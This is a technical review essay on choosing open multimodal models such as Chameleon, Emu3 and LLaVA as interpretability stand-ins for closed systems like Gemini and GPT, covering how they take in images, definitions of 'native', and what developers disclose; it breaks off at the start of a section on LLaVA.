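# Choosing open multimodal models as stand-ins for closed natively multimodal AI systems

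## Background: stand-in models and how they take in images and sound

A multimodal AI system can take in or produce more than one kind of data, such as text, photographs and recorded speech. Some of the most widely used, such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models, are closed, meaning that users can send inputs and read outputs but the developers keep the rest private. Other developers release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set by training, also called weights) anyone can download. Researchers who want to know how a closed system gets from a photograph to a sentence usually study an open-weight model as a stand-in, or proxy. They disagree about which open models are suitable, and only some of them explain their choice in print.

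### Why interpretability needs the weights

Interpretability research tries to explain what a model does by the computation inside it. Nearly all the models at issue are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or pieces of a picture, and keeps one running vector for each token. Every layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a second component, the MLP, works on each position alone. The running vector is the residual stream, and after $L$ layers it is simply a sum:

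$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are what attention and the MLP add at layer $l$. A researcher who has the weights can record any term of this sum, edit it, and see how the model's answer changes.

A closed system allows none of that. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) notes that developers' interfaces provide at most the log-probabilities of a few likely next tokens. The Claude and GPT-5 families don't provide even those, so the study had to exclude them from its experiments. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett et al., 2026) examines which research goals a closed model can serve. It concludes that a closed model is enough to prove that some system can perform a task. For work on internal mechanisms,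 it concludes that closed models are not enough and open-weight models are only "sometimes" enough, because tracing where a behaviour came from may also require the training data, the training code or saved checkpoints.

A closed product is often more than a single model, and may include a hidden system prompt, filters, web search or several networks working together. Outsiders cannot tell which part produced a given behaviour, so they may not know what the stand-in represents.

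### The inference behind every stand-in

Model A shows mechanism M. A resembles closed system B in the respects that produce M. So B probably shows M.

Laboratory work can establish the first premise. The resemblance claim is harder to establish because it requires knowing what produces M as well as knowing about B. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for this step. He describes a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, all of which are known to affect what it does. To make a good case for a stand-in, researchers would identify which of these matter for M and show that A and B share them.

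It also has to say what "the same mechanism" means. Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond: they do the same job, sit at the same depth, appear at the same point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight or activation space. He tried out two of these, depth and timing, on attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token, using nine random seeds of each of four small language models from the Pythia family. The heads appeared at about the same time everywhere, after roughly 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens. Their location varied, even between copies that differed only in their random seed. In the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others. So "B probably has such heads" is a far safer conclusion than "B has them in layer 3". (Trott measured where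 the heads look, and did not test what they contribute to the output.)

Chlenski and colleagues measured how similar models are on text. They gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families the same yes-or-no reading questions and recorded each model's log-odds, $\ell = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$. Then they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change, $\Delta\ell$, which shows how much the answer depended on that sentence. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was .718 for $\ell$ and .451 for $\Delta\ell$. When they deleted single words instead, the correlation for $\Delta\ell$ fell to .168. Models that give similar answers thus often depend on different parts of the input. These figures overstate the gap, though, because much of the correlation in $\ell$ comes from models agreeing on which questions deserve a yes. Among questions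 whose correct answer is yes, the correlations were .498 for $\ell$ and .428 for $\Delta\ell$, and among the rest the gap vanished.

One of their cases is a full stand-in inference, using the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to explain the closed GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked out the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% by counting shared words. On the other questions, it did so 47% of the time. The same stand-in can work well for some inputs and poorly for others, and here the open model's own behaviour hinted at which.

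### Four ways in for a picture

Multimodal models can differ in more ways than text models can, including in how they take in images. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a dog, 224 by 224 pixels, followed by the words "This animal is a". It should continue with "dog". Most designs first cut the image into patches. Patches of 14 by 14 pixels give a 16 by 16 grid, or 256 patches.

**Encoder and projector.** A separate network, the encoder, turns the patches into vectors. Its developers have often already trained it on captioned images so that its vectors align with language. A small projector then converts those vectors into a form the language model can take as input, and they are placed before the words in the sequence. The encoder has already done much of the recognition by this point, so a "dog" signal in the language model's first layer may come entirely from the encoder.

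**Cross-attention layers.** *The Evolution of Multimodal Model Architectures* (Wadekar, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach in detail. An encoder again processes the picture, and in the best-known designs a component called a resampler reduces the encoder's output to a fixed number of vectors. These vectors do not join the word sequence, so the residual stream has no image positions where a researcher could look for, say, a dog in the picture. Instead, extra layers inside the language model let the word positions attend to the image vectors. In Flamingo, an early model of this type, such a layer comes before the ordinary self-attention layer.

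With **discrete image tokens**, a tokenizer replaces each region of the picture with the closest entry in a fixed codebook, and the transformer treats the entries like words. Meta's Chameleon uses 1,024 tokens per image, drawn from a codebook of 8,192 entries (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*). Each token therefore carries at most 13 bits, so the whole picture comes to about 1.7 kilobytes, and the transformer never receives any detail the codes miss.

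**Raw patches.** An encoder-free model has no separate image encoder. A single linear layer maps each patch (588 numbers for a colour image) to a vector of the length the transformer uses, and the transformer does the rest of the visual processing. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) built models this way in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*.

Whenever the picture occupies part of the sequence, a special end-of-image token usually marks where it stops and the text resumes.

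Sound can follow similar routes. In NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, an encoder takes in a spectrogram (a chart of the energy at each pitch over time), shortens it eightfold and passes the result through a two-layer projector. The speech model Moshi instead converts speech into discrete audio tokens, eight per frame at 12.5 frames a second, or 100 tokens a second.

### Three ways out

Many models return only text. They are trained to predict words but not image patches, so the image serves only as context.

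In other models, the same transformer also produces images or sound. If the image consists of discrete tokens, the model predicts them one after another, like words, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. A model can also generate images without discrete tokens. As An and colleagues describe it, Transfusion trains one transformer on next-word prediction for text and diffusion (learning to remove noise) for image patches, with the diffusion objective weighted five times as heavily.

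The remaining arrangement attaches a separate generator to the language model. The language model may write a prompt for a standalone image model, or pass it vectors that summarise what to draw. Speech systems sometimes pair a large model that generates the reply with a small one that turns it into speech. In these systems, the separate generator produces the details of the picture or voice, so a study of the language model alone will miss them.

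An and colleagues sort models differently, by whether they return text, one other type of output such as video, or a free mixture of types. That puts Chameleon in the same group as Mamoda2.5, whose language backbone passes a plan to a separate diffusion module. The two are quite different for interpretability, and a user of a closed system cannot tell from a picture which kind of model made it.

### "Native" has no agreed meaning

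Developers and researchers often call models "natively multimodal", but definitions vary, so the label doesn't settle which open models resemble Gemini. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) applies it only to models that are trained from scratch on text and images, with no pretrained language model and no encoder based on CLIP (a network trained to match images with captions), and that can generate both images and text. Shukor and colleagues also require training from scratch on all modalities with no pretrained parts, but they include models that output only text. An and colleagues define the term by how deeply the modalities mix, and include both "early-fusion" models, which map everything into one shared space from the outset, and "mid-fusion" models, which keep separate encoders but tie them closely to the backbone.

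These classifications conflict. DeepSeek's Janus fails the test in *The Narrow Gate* because it builds on a pretrained language model, yet its successor Janus-Pro is on An and colleagues' list of native models. So is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, which cannot produce images. Their list is also hard to extend to new models because they explain mid-fusion in two ways, and a model can fit either explanation without fitting the other. They formally define mid-fusion as image features entering the backbone's middle layers, but when they describe training, they say it begins when the training signal reaches the encoder.

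Terms for fusion are also used inconsistently. *Multimodal Classification* (2021) lists several competing sets of terms. *Sparse Fusion for Multimodal Transformers* (2021) uses "late fusion" to mean running a separate transformer on each modality and adding up their scores at the end. Recent papers use the term differently, and *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) nearly reverses An and colleagues' usage. The table applies each team's definitions to the four input routes, with a dash for any route the team leaves out.

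| Input route | Wadekar and colleagues | Shukor and colleagues | An and colleagues | Hoche and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and projector | early | late | late or mid, depending on training | early |
| Cross-attention layers | deep | late | mid | late |
| Discrete image tokens | early | – | early | – |
| Raw patches | early | early | early | native |

Much of the confusion comes from using "native" to cover training history, input route and output arrangement, which are clearer when stated separately. Shukor and colleagues trained models with encoders from scratch, alongside encoder-free ones, so an encoder doesn't prove that a model began as a text model. An adapted model is a language model that its developers first trained on text and later gave images or sound. A jointly pretrained model learned from text and other modalities together from the start of pretraining. An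 any-to-any model both takes in and produces more than one modality. From here on, "native" appears only with its definition, and the input routes have the names given in the table's first column.

### Four basic methods

All four methods need access to the model's internals, and the dog photograph followed by "This animal is a" can illustrate each.

**Attention knockout** blocks some tokens from attending to others. A researcher zeroes the attention from the words to the image patches in chosen layers, then checks whether the model still answers "dog". If it does, the information reached the words by another path or in another layer.

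**Activation patching** copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on a cat photograph, saves the vector at one position and layer, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes a dog photograph. If the answer changes from "dog" to "cat", that vector was enough to change the answer.

**A probe** is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the species, from the model's vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain that information, though the model may not use it. Serra and colleagues use a similar method that needs no training. For each picture, they find the 30 nearest neighbours in the residual stream and count how many show the same kind of object.

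**A sparse autoencoder** is a second network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few features chosen from a large set. On the dog photograph, one feature might respond to fur and another to dogs in general. The researcher can switch off the dog feature to see whether "dog" disappears. The features can change with the random seed used to train the autoencoder, so Chlenski and colleagues suspect that they may also match poorly between models.

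## What is known about the closed systems

To argue that an open model resembles a closed one, researchers need facts about the closed model, which they get mostly from what its developer publishes at release. This is sometimes a long technical report, but more often a model card or system card, which describes how the developer made and tested the model and usually devotes most of its pages to abilities and safety. Google and OpenAI explained more about design in 2023 and 2024 than they did in the corresponding parts of their later cards.

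### What the first reports gave away

In its first Gemini report, published in December 2023, Google stated that it had trained the models jointly on text, images, audio and video. The models could also output images as discrete image tokens. Google said only that its method for image input drew on the earlier models Flamingo, CoCa and PaLI. All three have an image encoder, but they connect it differently. Flamingo uses cross-attention layers, while PaLI puts the encoder's vectors in the same sequence as the words. The Gemini models received audio as features from a separate speech network, the Universal Speech Model. Google gave parameter counts only for the two smallest versions, which have 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters.

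Google did not state whether Gemini represented input images with the same tokens it used to generate images. Chameleon uses the same tokens for both, so this missing detail matters to anyone who wants to use Chameleon as the stand-in.

OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024, has the clearest claim of a single network. It describes a model that accepts text, audio, images and video, produces text, audio and images, and processes all of them in one neural network trained "end-to-end", meaning that the training signal reached every part. The description doesn't specify when training on images began. It would also fit a text model that OpenAI had extended and then trained as a whole, or a network with an encoder inside it.

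### What the later cards contain

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) uses the label "natively multimodal" without defining it. Google's description of the architecture applies "native multimodal support" only to inputs (text, vision and audio). Gemini 3 Pro accepts up to a million tokens of text, images, audio and video but returns only text. A stand-in chosen because it outputs images as discrete tokens therefore matches the 2023 Gemini rather than Gemini 3 Pro.

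According to its model card, Gemini 3 Pro is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", and its pretraining data included text, code, images, audio and video. Together, these statements make it unlikely that Google added vision to a finished text model. They don't establish that the modalities were mixed from the first step, because pretraining could have started with text alone. It is also unclear whether Google would count a separately trained image encoder as "a prior model". Gemini 3 Pro is probably a jointly pretrained model, but Google made a stronger claim about Gemini 1.

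Google states that Gemini 3 Pro is a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". Two image patches of the same dog may therefore pass through different weights. A dense model uses the same weights for every patch, so a dense stand-in has no routing step to study. Google does not give the total number of parameters or the number active for each token. It lists the kinds of training data source (public datasets, crawled pages, licensed material, user data and synthetic data) but not their amounts or proportions.

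The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is three short paragraphs long. In it, OpenAI says it used "diverse datasets", filtered them, and taught the model to reason through reinforcement learning. The section does not mention an encoder, a parameter count or the order in which the model was trained on text and images. The model does accept images, since OpenAI tested its safety on requests that combine them with text.

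OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure connected with the European Union's AI Act, adds that Astra, too, is not a fine-tune of an earlier model. The summary's disclosures on the types and quantities of training data also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which would include GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor, if it counts as such a release. The quantities can show how much of the data was visual, but not when in training the visual data was used.

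Anthropic's March 2024 model card for the Claude 3 family described models that take text and images and return text. The card is too old to be evidence of how Claude Fable 5.2 works.

### One product name, several models

Even good disclosures don't help a reader who applies them to the wrong model, which is an easy mistake to make. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its releases, listed separate cards in late November 2026 for Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, Nano Banana 2.1, which makes and edits images, and Gemini 3.8 Audio. A user who asks a Gemini product to draw a dog, and then asks what breed it is, may be using two models. The index doesn't show how closely the models are related. Gemini 2.5 Flash shares a card with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Image have separate cards.

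Version numbers are also a poor guide to which model a system is based on. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), the "3.5" speech models are based on Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live has the same base (Google DeepMind, 2026), although "Flash" is the name of a separate line of Gemini models.

The newest case is Gemini 4 Live, announced on 2 December in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026). TrustList's software directory entry, *Gemini 4 Live*, reports from Google's model card that the system builds mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, with extra abilities from a model called Gemini 4 Hydrogen. This report is second-hand, and TrustList marks it as not yet independently verified. The reported knowledge cutoff of January 2025 supports it, because Gemini 3 Pro has the same cutoff. If the report is right,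 a researcher who tests how "Gemini 4" processes speech is mostly testing a model from 2025.

Gemini 3 Pro returns only text, but Live Translate, which is based on it, produces speech. Google may have trained the transformer further until it could predict audio tokens, or attached a separate speech generator to it. Gemini 3 Pro may also have been able to produce sound all along, without Google offering the feature. In the Live Translate card, Google DeepMind calls audio one of the "additional outputs of Gemini". For the architecture, it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card, which doesn't explain how the model might produce sound.

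Gemini Omni's architecture is just as unclear. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a transformer that takes in text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. Google also writes that it "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models". That could mean one network trained on both jobs, or a Gemini model that passes instructions to a separate video generator. In the second case, a study of the language model alone would miss what the video generator does.

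OpenAI similarly offers GPT-6 as Astra, Sol and Luna, and its agents, called dots, run on Astra. In the system card, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from newer versions than the ones it launched. The same name can therefore refer to different weights at different times.

### Why testing from outside cannot settle the design

Since the documents leave so much open, it is tempting to work out the design from behaviour. The trouble is that a tester only ever sees the whole service:

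$$y = g\big(M(p(x))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the file the user uploads, $p$ is any processing the service applies to the file before passing it to the model $M$, and $g$ is any processing applied to the model's answer before the user receives it. The tester chooses $x$ and reads the returned answer, $y$. Very different combinations of $p$ and $M$ can produce the same $y$. With an open-weight model, researchers run $p$ themselves and can inspect its output.

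A product that holds spoken conversations may use a language model that never receives sound. In ChatGPT's first voice mode, one model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered the transcript, and a third model read the answer aloud, as OpenAI explained when it launched GPT-4o in 2024. The language model received no information about tone of voice, background noise or who was speaking.

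Those losses suggest testing whether the system can distinguish the same sentence spoken in a cheerful and a furious voice. If it can, the model did not work from a bare transcript. But a system whose transcriber adds the label "angry" would also pass, as would a model with an audio encoder or one that reads discrete audio tokens. Outside tests are worth running because they can rule out some designs, but they leave several possible, often the ones researchers disagree about.

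Pictures have the same problem. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*, the specification of an older model, gives 768 by 768 pixels as the standard resolution for video, which suggests but doesn't prove that the service resizes frames before the model receives them. If it does, a frame of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels keeps about 7% of its pixels. A small street sign could be illegible before it reaches the model, and a tester would wrongly blame the model's vision. The other limits in the specification don't help much. It allows 3,000 images per prompt and a context of 128,000 tokens. That would be about 43 tokens per image if a user can reach both limits at once, but the image limit may only be a general cap on uploads.

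Services also add steps on the output side. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the safeguards it uses in production, such as classifiers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on safeguards that act at inference time. A refusal to describe a photograph may therefore come from a safeguard rather than from the model.

*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent attempt to compare closed and open systems from outside, but it still runs into this limit. The researchers gave 14 systems 273 multiple-choice questions, each with text, sound and either a picture or a video. Six of the systems were Gemini models, and most of the other eight were open-weight. The researchers damaged the inputs one at a time and in combination, for example by shuffling words, adding visual noise or muting part of the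 soundtrack, but never removed an input entirely. They supplied video as extracted frames, which left less of the sampling to each service, but a service could still resize those frames or transcribe the sound.

A model's response to damaged sound reveals little about its design. At the heaviest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points when part of the soundtrack was muted but rose by two points when it was distorted. One would expect this pattern if the service transcribed speech first, since a transcriber can often make out distorted words but can't recover silent ones. But Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open-weight model that takes in sound through an audio encoder, showed the same pattern, losing 7.1 points to muting and less than 0.1 to distortion, so the pattern is not evidence of a hidden transcriber. The muting figures probably understate the harm, because human checkers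 had discarded 56% of the most heavily muted clips as impossible to interpret, and the remaining clips were likely easier.

Visual noise separated the two groups no better. It lowered accuracy by an average of 11.6 points for the Gemini models and 11.3 for the others, although the Gemini models started from higher scores. When the picture was very noisy, all 14 systems did worse with lightly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. Kang and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on the picture once the text is visibly broken, but they leave the internal cause to future work with probes and controlled training. This similarity between open and closed systems is encouraging for the use of stand-ins, but it doesn't show that they fail for the same reason. Testers also can't use a behavior that all the systems share to tell their designs apart.

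The table shows what the developers disclosed in their own documents. "Partly" means that a developer gave a hint or a general category. For outputs, both "yes" and "no" mean that the developer disclosed the answer. The GPT-6 Astra row is based on OpenAI's training summary and the data section of the model's system card, and dashes mark outputs that the data section doesn't cover. The Gemini 3 Pro row may not apply to Gemini 4 Argon, which has its own card. Claude has no row because its 2024 card is too old to rely on.

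| System | Training route | Encoder | Image output | Audio output | Size | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1 (2023) | disclosed | partly | disclosed: yes | disclosed: no | partly | partly |
| GPT-4o (2024) | partly | unknown | disclosed: yes | disclosed: yes | unknown | partly |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | partly | unknown | disclosed: no | disclosed: no | unknown | partly |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate (2026) | partly | unknown | disclosed: no | disclosed: yes | unknown | partly |
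| Gemini Omni Flash (2026) | partly | unknown | partly | disclosed: yes, with video | unknown | partly |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | partly | unknown | – | – | unknown | partly |

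## The case for models that read and write images as tokens

In its report on the first Gemini models, Google described training them jointly on several modalities and having them output images as discrete tokens. Two families of open-weight models, Meta's Chameleon and Emu3 from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), match much of that description. In each, a single transformer learns to read and generate images as sequences of tokens. Meta and BAAI trained these models from scratch instead of starting from a pretrained language model.

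Meta (2024) said that using tokens for both text and images makes a model easier to design, maintain and scale. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model*, Chameleon's creators also said that it learns to reason over images and text jointly, which they thought impossible with a separate encoder for each input. An and colleagues rank models that put every modality into one shared space from the outset as the most complete form of native modelling. None of these claims is about using such models as stand-ins for closed systems. Serra and colleagues imply that the models can serve this purpose, because they chose Chameleon and Emu3 when they wanted models that fit their strict definition of "native".

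If Google trained Gemini on all its modalities together, then Gemini's internals reflect the effects of joint training, and the place to look for those effects is an open network with a similar training history. In an adapted model, a "dog" feature in the middle layers might come from the text-only training, the image encoder, or the training after developers joined the two. Chameleon learned text and images together, which removes most of that ambiguity. It also learned to assign probabilities to image tokens as well as words, so a researcher can measure the probability it gave each patch of a dog picture, which isn't possible with a model trained to predict only text.

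### How Chameleon handles a picture

Chameleon represents the dog photograph, at 512 by 512 pixels, as a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 tokens, so each token stands for a region of about 16 by 16 pixels. According to Georgia Tech's lecture slides *L15 Chameleon*, the image tokenizer is largely based on an earlier image compressor called VQGAN, with extra training losses for faces and salient objects, so its codes preserve some parts of a picture more faithfully than others.

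Meta trained a separate tokenizer for text on a subset of the training data. The two streams then go into one sequence: 1,024 image tokens, the end-of-image token, and "This animal is a". From here on, the transformer does the same job at every position, which is to predict the next token. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i \,\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is a token of either kind and $w_i$ is the weight its developers give it. In Chameleon, image tokens and text tokens both count towards the loss. In LLaVA, one of the adapted models that Serra and colleagues compared it with, $w_i$ is zero for every image token.

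In Chameleon, each image position can attend only to earlier positions, as in a language model. Georgia Tech's slides contrast this with Show-o and Transfusion, which let positions within an image attend to one another in both directions. In Chameleon, the top-left corner of an image therefore never receives information from the rest of the image. The last image token is the first position that can draw on the whole image. Serra and colleagues found that the next position, the end-of-image token, carries much of the image information that reaches the text.

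Training one network on such a mixture can be unstable, and Tom's Guide lists optimisation stability among the problems Meta's team had to overcome. Attention is a known source of instability. It scores each pair of positions by multiplying a query vector $q$ with a key vector $k$, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. If the vectors grow during training, one score can dominate the others and the layer almost stops learning. *Emu3.5* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the report on BAAI's later model, describes a common remedy, which is to normalise the queries and keys before multiplying them.

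### Emu3 and its larger successor

*Emu3* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. It follows the design of language models such as Llama 2, with a vocabulary enlarged to hold 32,768 image codes. Each code covers 8 by 8 pixels, so a 512 by 512 picture becomes 4,096 tokens, four times as many as in Chameleon. A clip of four video frames at that size also becomes 4,096 tokens.

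A typical training sequence contains a caption, the image's resolution written as plain text, and then the image tokens, with a marker at the end of each row. This order teaches the model to generate an image from a caption. In part of the data, the caption comes after the image instead, which teaches the model to describe images. Both tasks use the same weights and the same loss.

Wang and colleagues set $w_i$ to 0.5 for image tokens so that pictures would not dominate. Pictures still get most of the weight, because 4,096 image tokens at half weight count as much as 2,048 text tokens, and a caption might have only a hundred.

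Wang and colleagues trained Emu3's weights from scratch, but its training data came partly and indirectly from a closed model. They had OpenAI's GPT-4V write about a million image descriptions, fine-tuned an earlier BAAI model, Emu2, to imitate them, and used the result to caption Emu3's training images. If Emu3's descriptions resemble those of an OpenAI model, these captions may be the reason, so the resemblance is weak evidence of shared mechanisms.

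Emu3.5 looks at first like the same kind of model at a more useful size. It has 34.1 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 13 trillion tokens. More than half of the training mixture was frames from about 63 million videos, interleaved with transcripts of their speech. The new tokenizer has a codebook of 131,072 entries and encodes a 512 by 512 image in only 1,024 tokens.

However, Cui and colleagues initialised the transformer from Qwen3, a text model. That makes Emu3.5 an adapted model, regardless of how long it was trained afterwards and despite the word "native" in its title. They also trained the tokenizer to reproduce features from SigLIP, a network that matches images with captions, to put more meaning into the image codes. A "dog" signal in the first layer could therefore come partly from SigLIP, just as it can come partly from the encoder in other adapted models. An and colleagues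 list Emu3.5 as native, alongside Chameleon, but it is unsuitable as a stand-in for a model trained jointly from scratch.

The table compares the three designs. The last column shows the most information the tokens can carry, which is the number of tokens times the base-2 logarithm of the codebook size.

| Model | Parameters | Starting point | Tokens for a 512 × 512 image | Codebook | Maximum information |
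|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 7 and 34 billion | scratch | 1,024 | 8,192 | 1.7 kB |
| Emu3 | 8 billion | scratch | 4,096 | 32,768 | 7.7 kB |
| Emu3.5 | 34.1 billion | Qwen3 | 1,024 | 131,072 | 2.2 kB |

### What researchers can actually download

Chameleon's chief attraction is that it can write images as well as read them, but the released models output only text. Meta released the 7B and 34B versions in June 2024, tuned for safety and under a research-only licence. It said that risks remained and that it was not releasing the image generation model "at this time". The download form asks for a name, date of birth, country and affiliation, and Meta's *Chameleon Research License* requires an acknowledgement in any publication. The safety tuning can also cause refusals, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises users who meet one to try a more concrete question. In a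 knockout experiment, a researcher would need to check that a missing answer isn't a refusal the intact model would also have given.

Within weeks, an outside group got the released model to generate images. In *ANOLE*, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model pretrained on images should already have this ability. They froze nearly all of the 7B model and trained only the part of the output layer that scores image tokens, which has fewer than 40 million parameters, or under 0.6% of the total. Training used 5,859 images and took about half an hour on eight GPUs. The resulting model, Anole, can also alternate images with text.

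Chern and colleagues changed nothing before the output layer, so on any given input Anole's residual stream should be the same as that of the released Chameleon. Researchers can therefore combine interpretability results from the two models without worrying that fine-tuning changed the features. Training so few parameters on so few images could hardly have taught the model to generate images from nothing, which suggests that much of what Chameleon needs for this survived in its weights. It is harder to say how much survived, because Chern and colleagues evaluated Anole by showing sample images and used no benchmark. Anole is also not a recovered copy of the generator that Meta kept.

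Researchers who need alternating text and pictures have few other options. *Thinking with Generated Images*, a 2025 paper about models that draw as part of their reasoning, builds on Anole. It gives two reasons for this choice: many open models described as unifying understanding and generation return only text or only an image at a time, and using 1,024 tokens per picture limits the computation required.

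BAAI's release had a different gap, because each Emu3 checkpoint specialized in either images or text. After pretraining, Wang and colleagues made Emu3-Gen by continuing training with the loss on image tokens only. For Emu3-Chat, they dropped the loss on image tokens and trained the model to answer in text. Serra and colleagues wanted one model that did both, so they fine-tuned Emu3-Gen on a balanced mixture of image and text data. Their findings about "Emu3" therefore describe this modified model rather than one BAAI trained. The fine-tuning was a reasonable fix, but it could have changed how image information reaches the text.

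The model's code repository, BAAI's *Emu3* (2024), records that in October 2024 BAAI added Emu3-Stage1, a checkpoint from before the model was split into specialised versions. It can caption images and also generate them at 512 by 512 pixels. Because it has neither specialisation, it looks like the better choice for studying what joint training produces. It has had no instruction tuning, so prompts have to be simple, but "This animal is a" should work. As of March 2025, BAAI hadn't released the pretraining scripts, which limits any attempt to trace a mechanism back to how it was learned.

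The difficulty with Emu3.5 is that it generates images slowly. BAAI released a general model and one specialised in producing images. In late November 2025, BAAI warned on its download page, *Emu3.5* (2025), that either might take several minutes per image. Cui and colleagues had built a version about 20 times faster, which predicts an image's tokens in parallel instead of one by one, but its weights were not yet available. Experiments that need thousands of generated images would therefore be slow on the public models, though experiments that only read images would not be affected.

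### Objections

The usual complaint about these models is that they understand pictures less well than adapted ones do. Emu3's developers report that it beat LLaVA-1.6, an adapted model of similar size, on seven of 15 benchmarks, but LLaVA-1.6 was a modest baseline and stronger adapted models have appeared since. There is little evidence on Emu3.5, because Cui and colleagues' experiments concern generating pictures and predicting scenes, with no section on answering questions about images. Weak understanding limits a stand-in study because a model that can't read charts has no chart-reading mechanism to find, so a researcher can't use it to conclude anything about how Gemini reads them.

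Loss of detail is the more basic problem, since it follows from the design. An uncompressed 512 by 512 colour picture takes about 786 kilobytes. Chameleon's tokens for it can hold at most 1.7 kilobytes, roughly 1/470 as much. If two street signs produce the same codes, the transformer cannot tell them apart, so studying it will not explain how to do so. Bigger codebooks help slowly. Going from 8,192 entries to 131,072 makes the codebook 16 times larger but adds only four bits per token. Emu3 keeps much more detail, but its sequences are four times as long.

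The loss of image detail is in one respect easier to study here than in a model with a continuous encoder, because BAAI published Emu3's tokenizer and a researcher can convert a photograph to tokens and back and inspect the result. If a sign in the photograph comes back blurred, the tokens probably failed to preserve it. A sharp result is weaker evidence that the tokens kept the detail, because decoders can fill in plausible detail. Cui and colleagues offer an optional second decoder for Emu3.5 that renders text and faces better from the same tokens, so the added sharpness must come from the decoder.

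It is unclear whether closed systems read or write images as discrete codes. Google's 2023 statement covered only image output, and no developer has disclosed that a current closed system does either. Closed systems may not do so for reading, judging by open models. An and colleagues report that the leading image-understanding models mostly feed continuous vectors to the transformer, to avoid losing information to a codebook. Closed developers face the same trade-off and may well have made the same choice, though that is a guess.

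Cui and colleagues report that Emu3.5 generates and edits images about as well as Google's closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. This does little to support using Emu3.5 as a stand-in, because models that work quite differently can produce similarly good images. Qwen-Image, an open diffusion model, scored close to both in several of the same tests.

None of the three models accepts audio, either. Emu3.5's training data included the speech from its videos only as transcripts. Newer models have begun to fill this gap. An and colleagues list LongCat-Next, from April 2026, as a discrete-token model that handles text, images and audio as both input and output, with 68.5 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token.

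A defender of Chameleon could accept nearly all of this and still argue that it is sometimes more useful to study than a more capable model, because it learned words and pictures together from the start. Nobody in this literature seems to have made that argument at length, but it would explain why researchers study a 2024 model when far better ones exist. Suppose they want to know whether a network trained this way keeps words and pictures separate in its residual stream. They can't find out by studying a stronger model that began as a text model, because any separation might be left over from its text-only training.

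The reply works for questions about what joint training can produce. It is less useful for questions about Gemini, because a clean example of joint training is no more likely to resemble Gemini. Chameleon is also not a perfectly clean example, since it differs from LLaVA in its tokenizer, data and loss on image tokens as well as its training history. Any of these could explain differences in how the two models work internally.

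## The case for language models with vision added

Adapted models lack the training history that mainly makes Chameleon appealing as a stand-in, but they have practical advantages. They answer hard questions about pictures, they come in many sizes, and most can be compared with the text-only language model they were built from. Much of the published interpretability work on vision uses them, along with tools first built for text models. Few researchers argue in print that adapted models are good stand-ins for closed systems, but many imply it by choosing to study them.

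If closed systems read images as continuous vectors, which their developers haven't confirmed, an adapted model also resembles them more than Chameleon does in how it takes in images.

### LLaVA

LLaVA, which uses an encoder and projector, is the simplest of the widely studied designs. If the projector is linear and the CLIP encoder has turned patch $i$ into the vector $e_i$, the starting vector at that image position is

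$$h_i^{(0)} = W e_i$$

where $W$ is a matrix learned in training.

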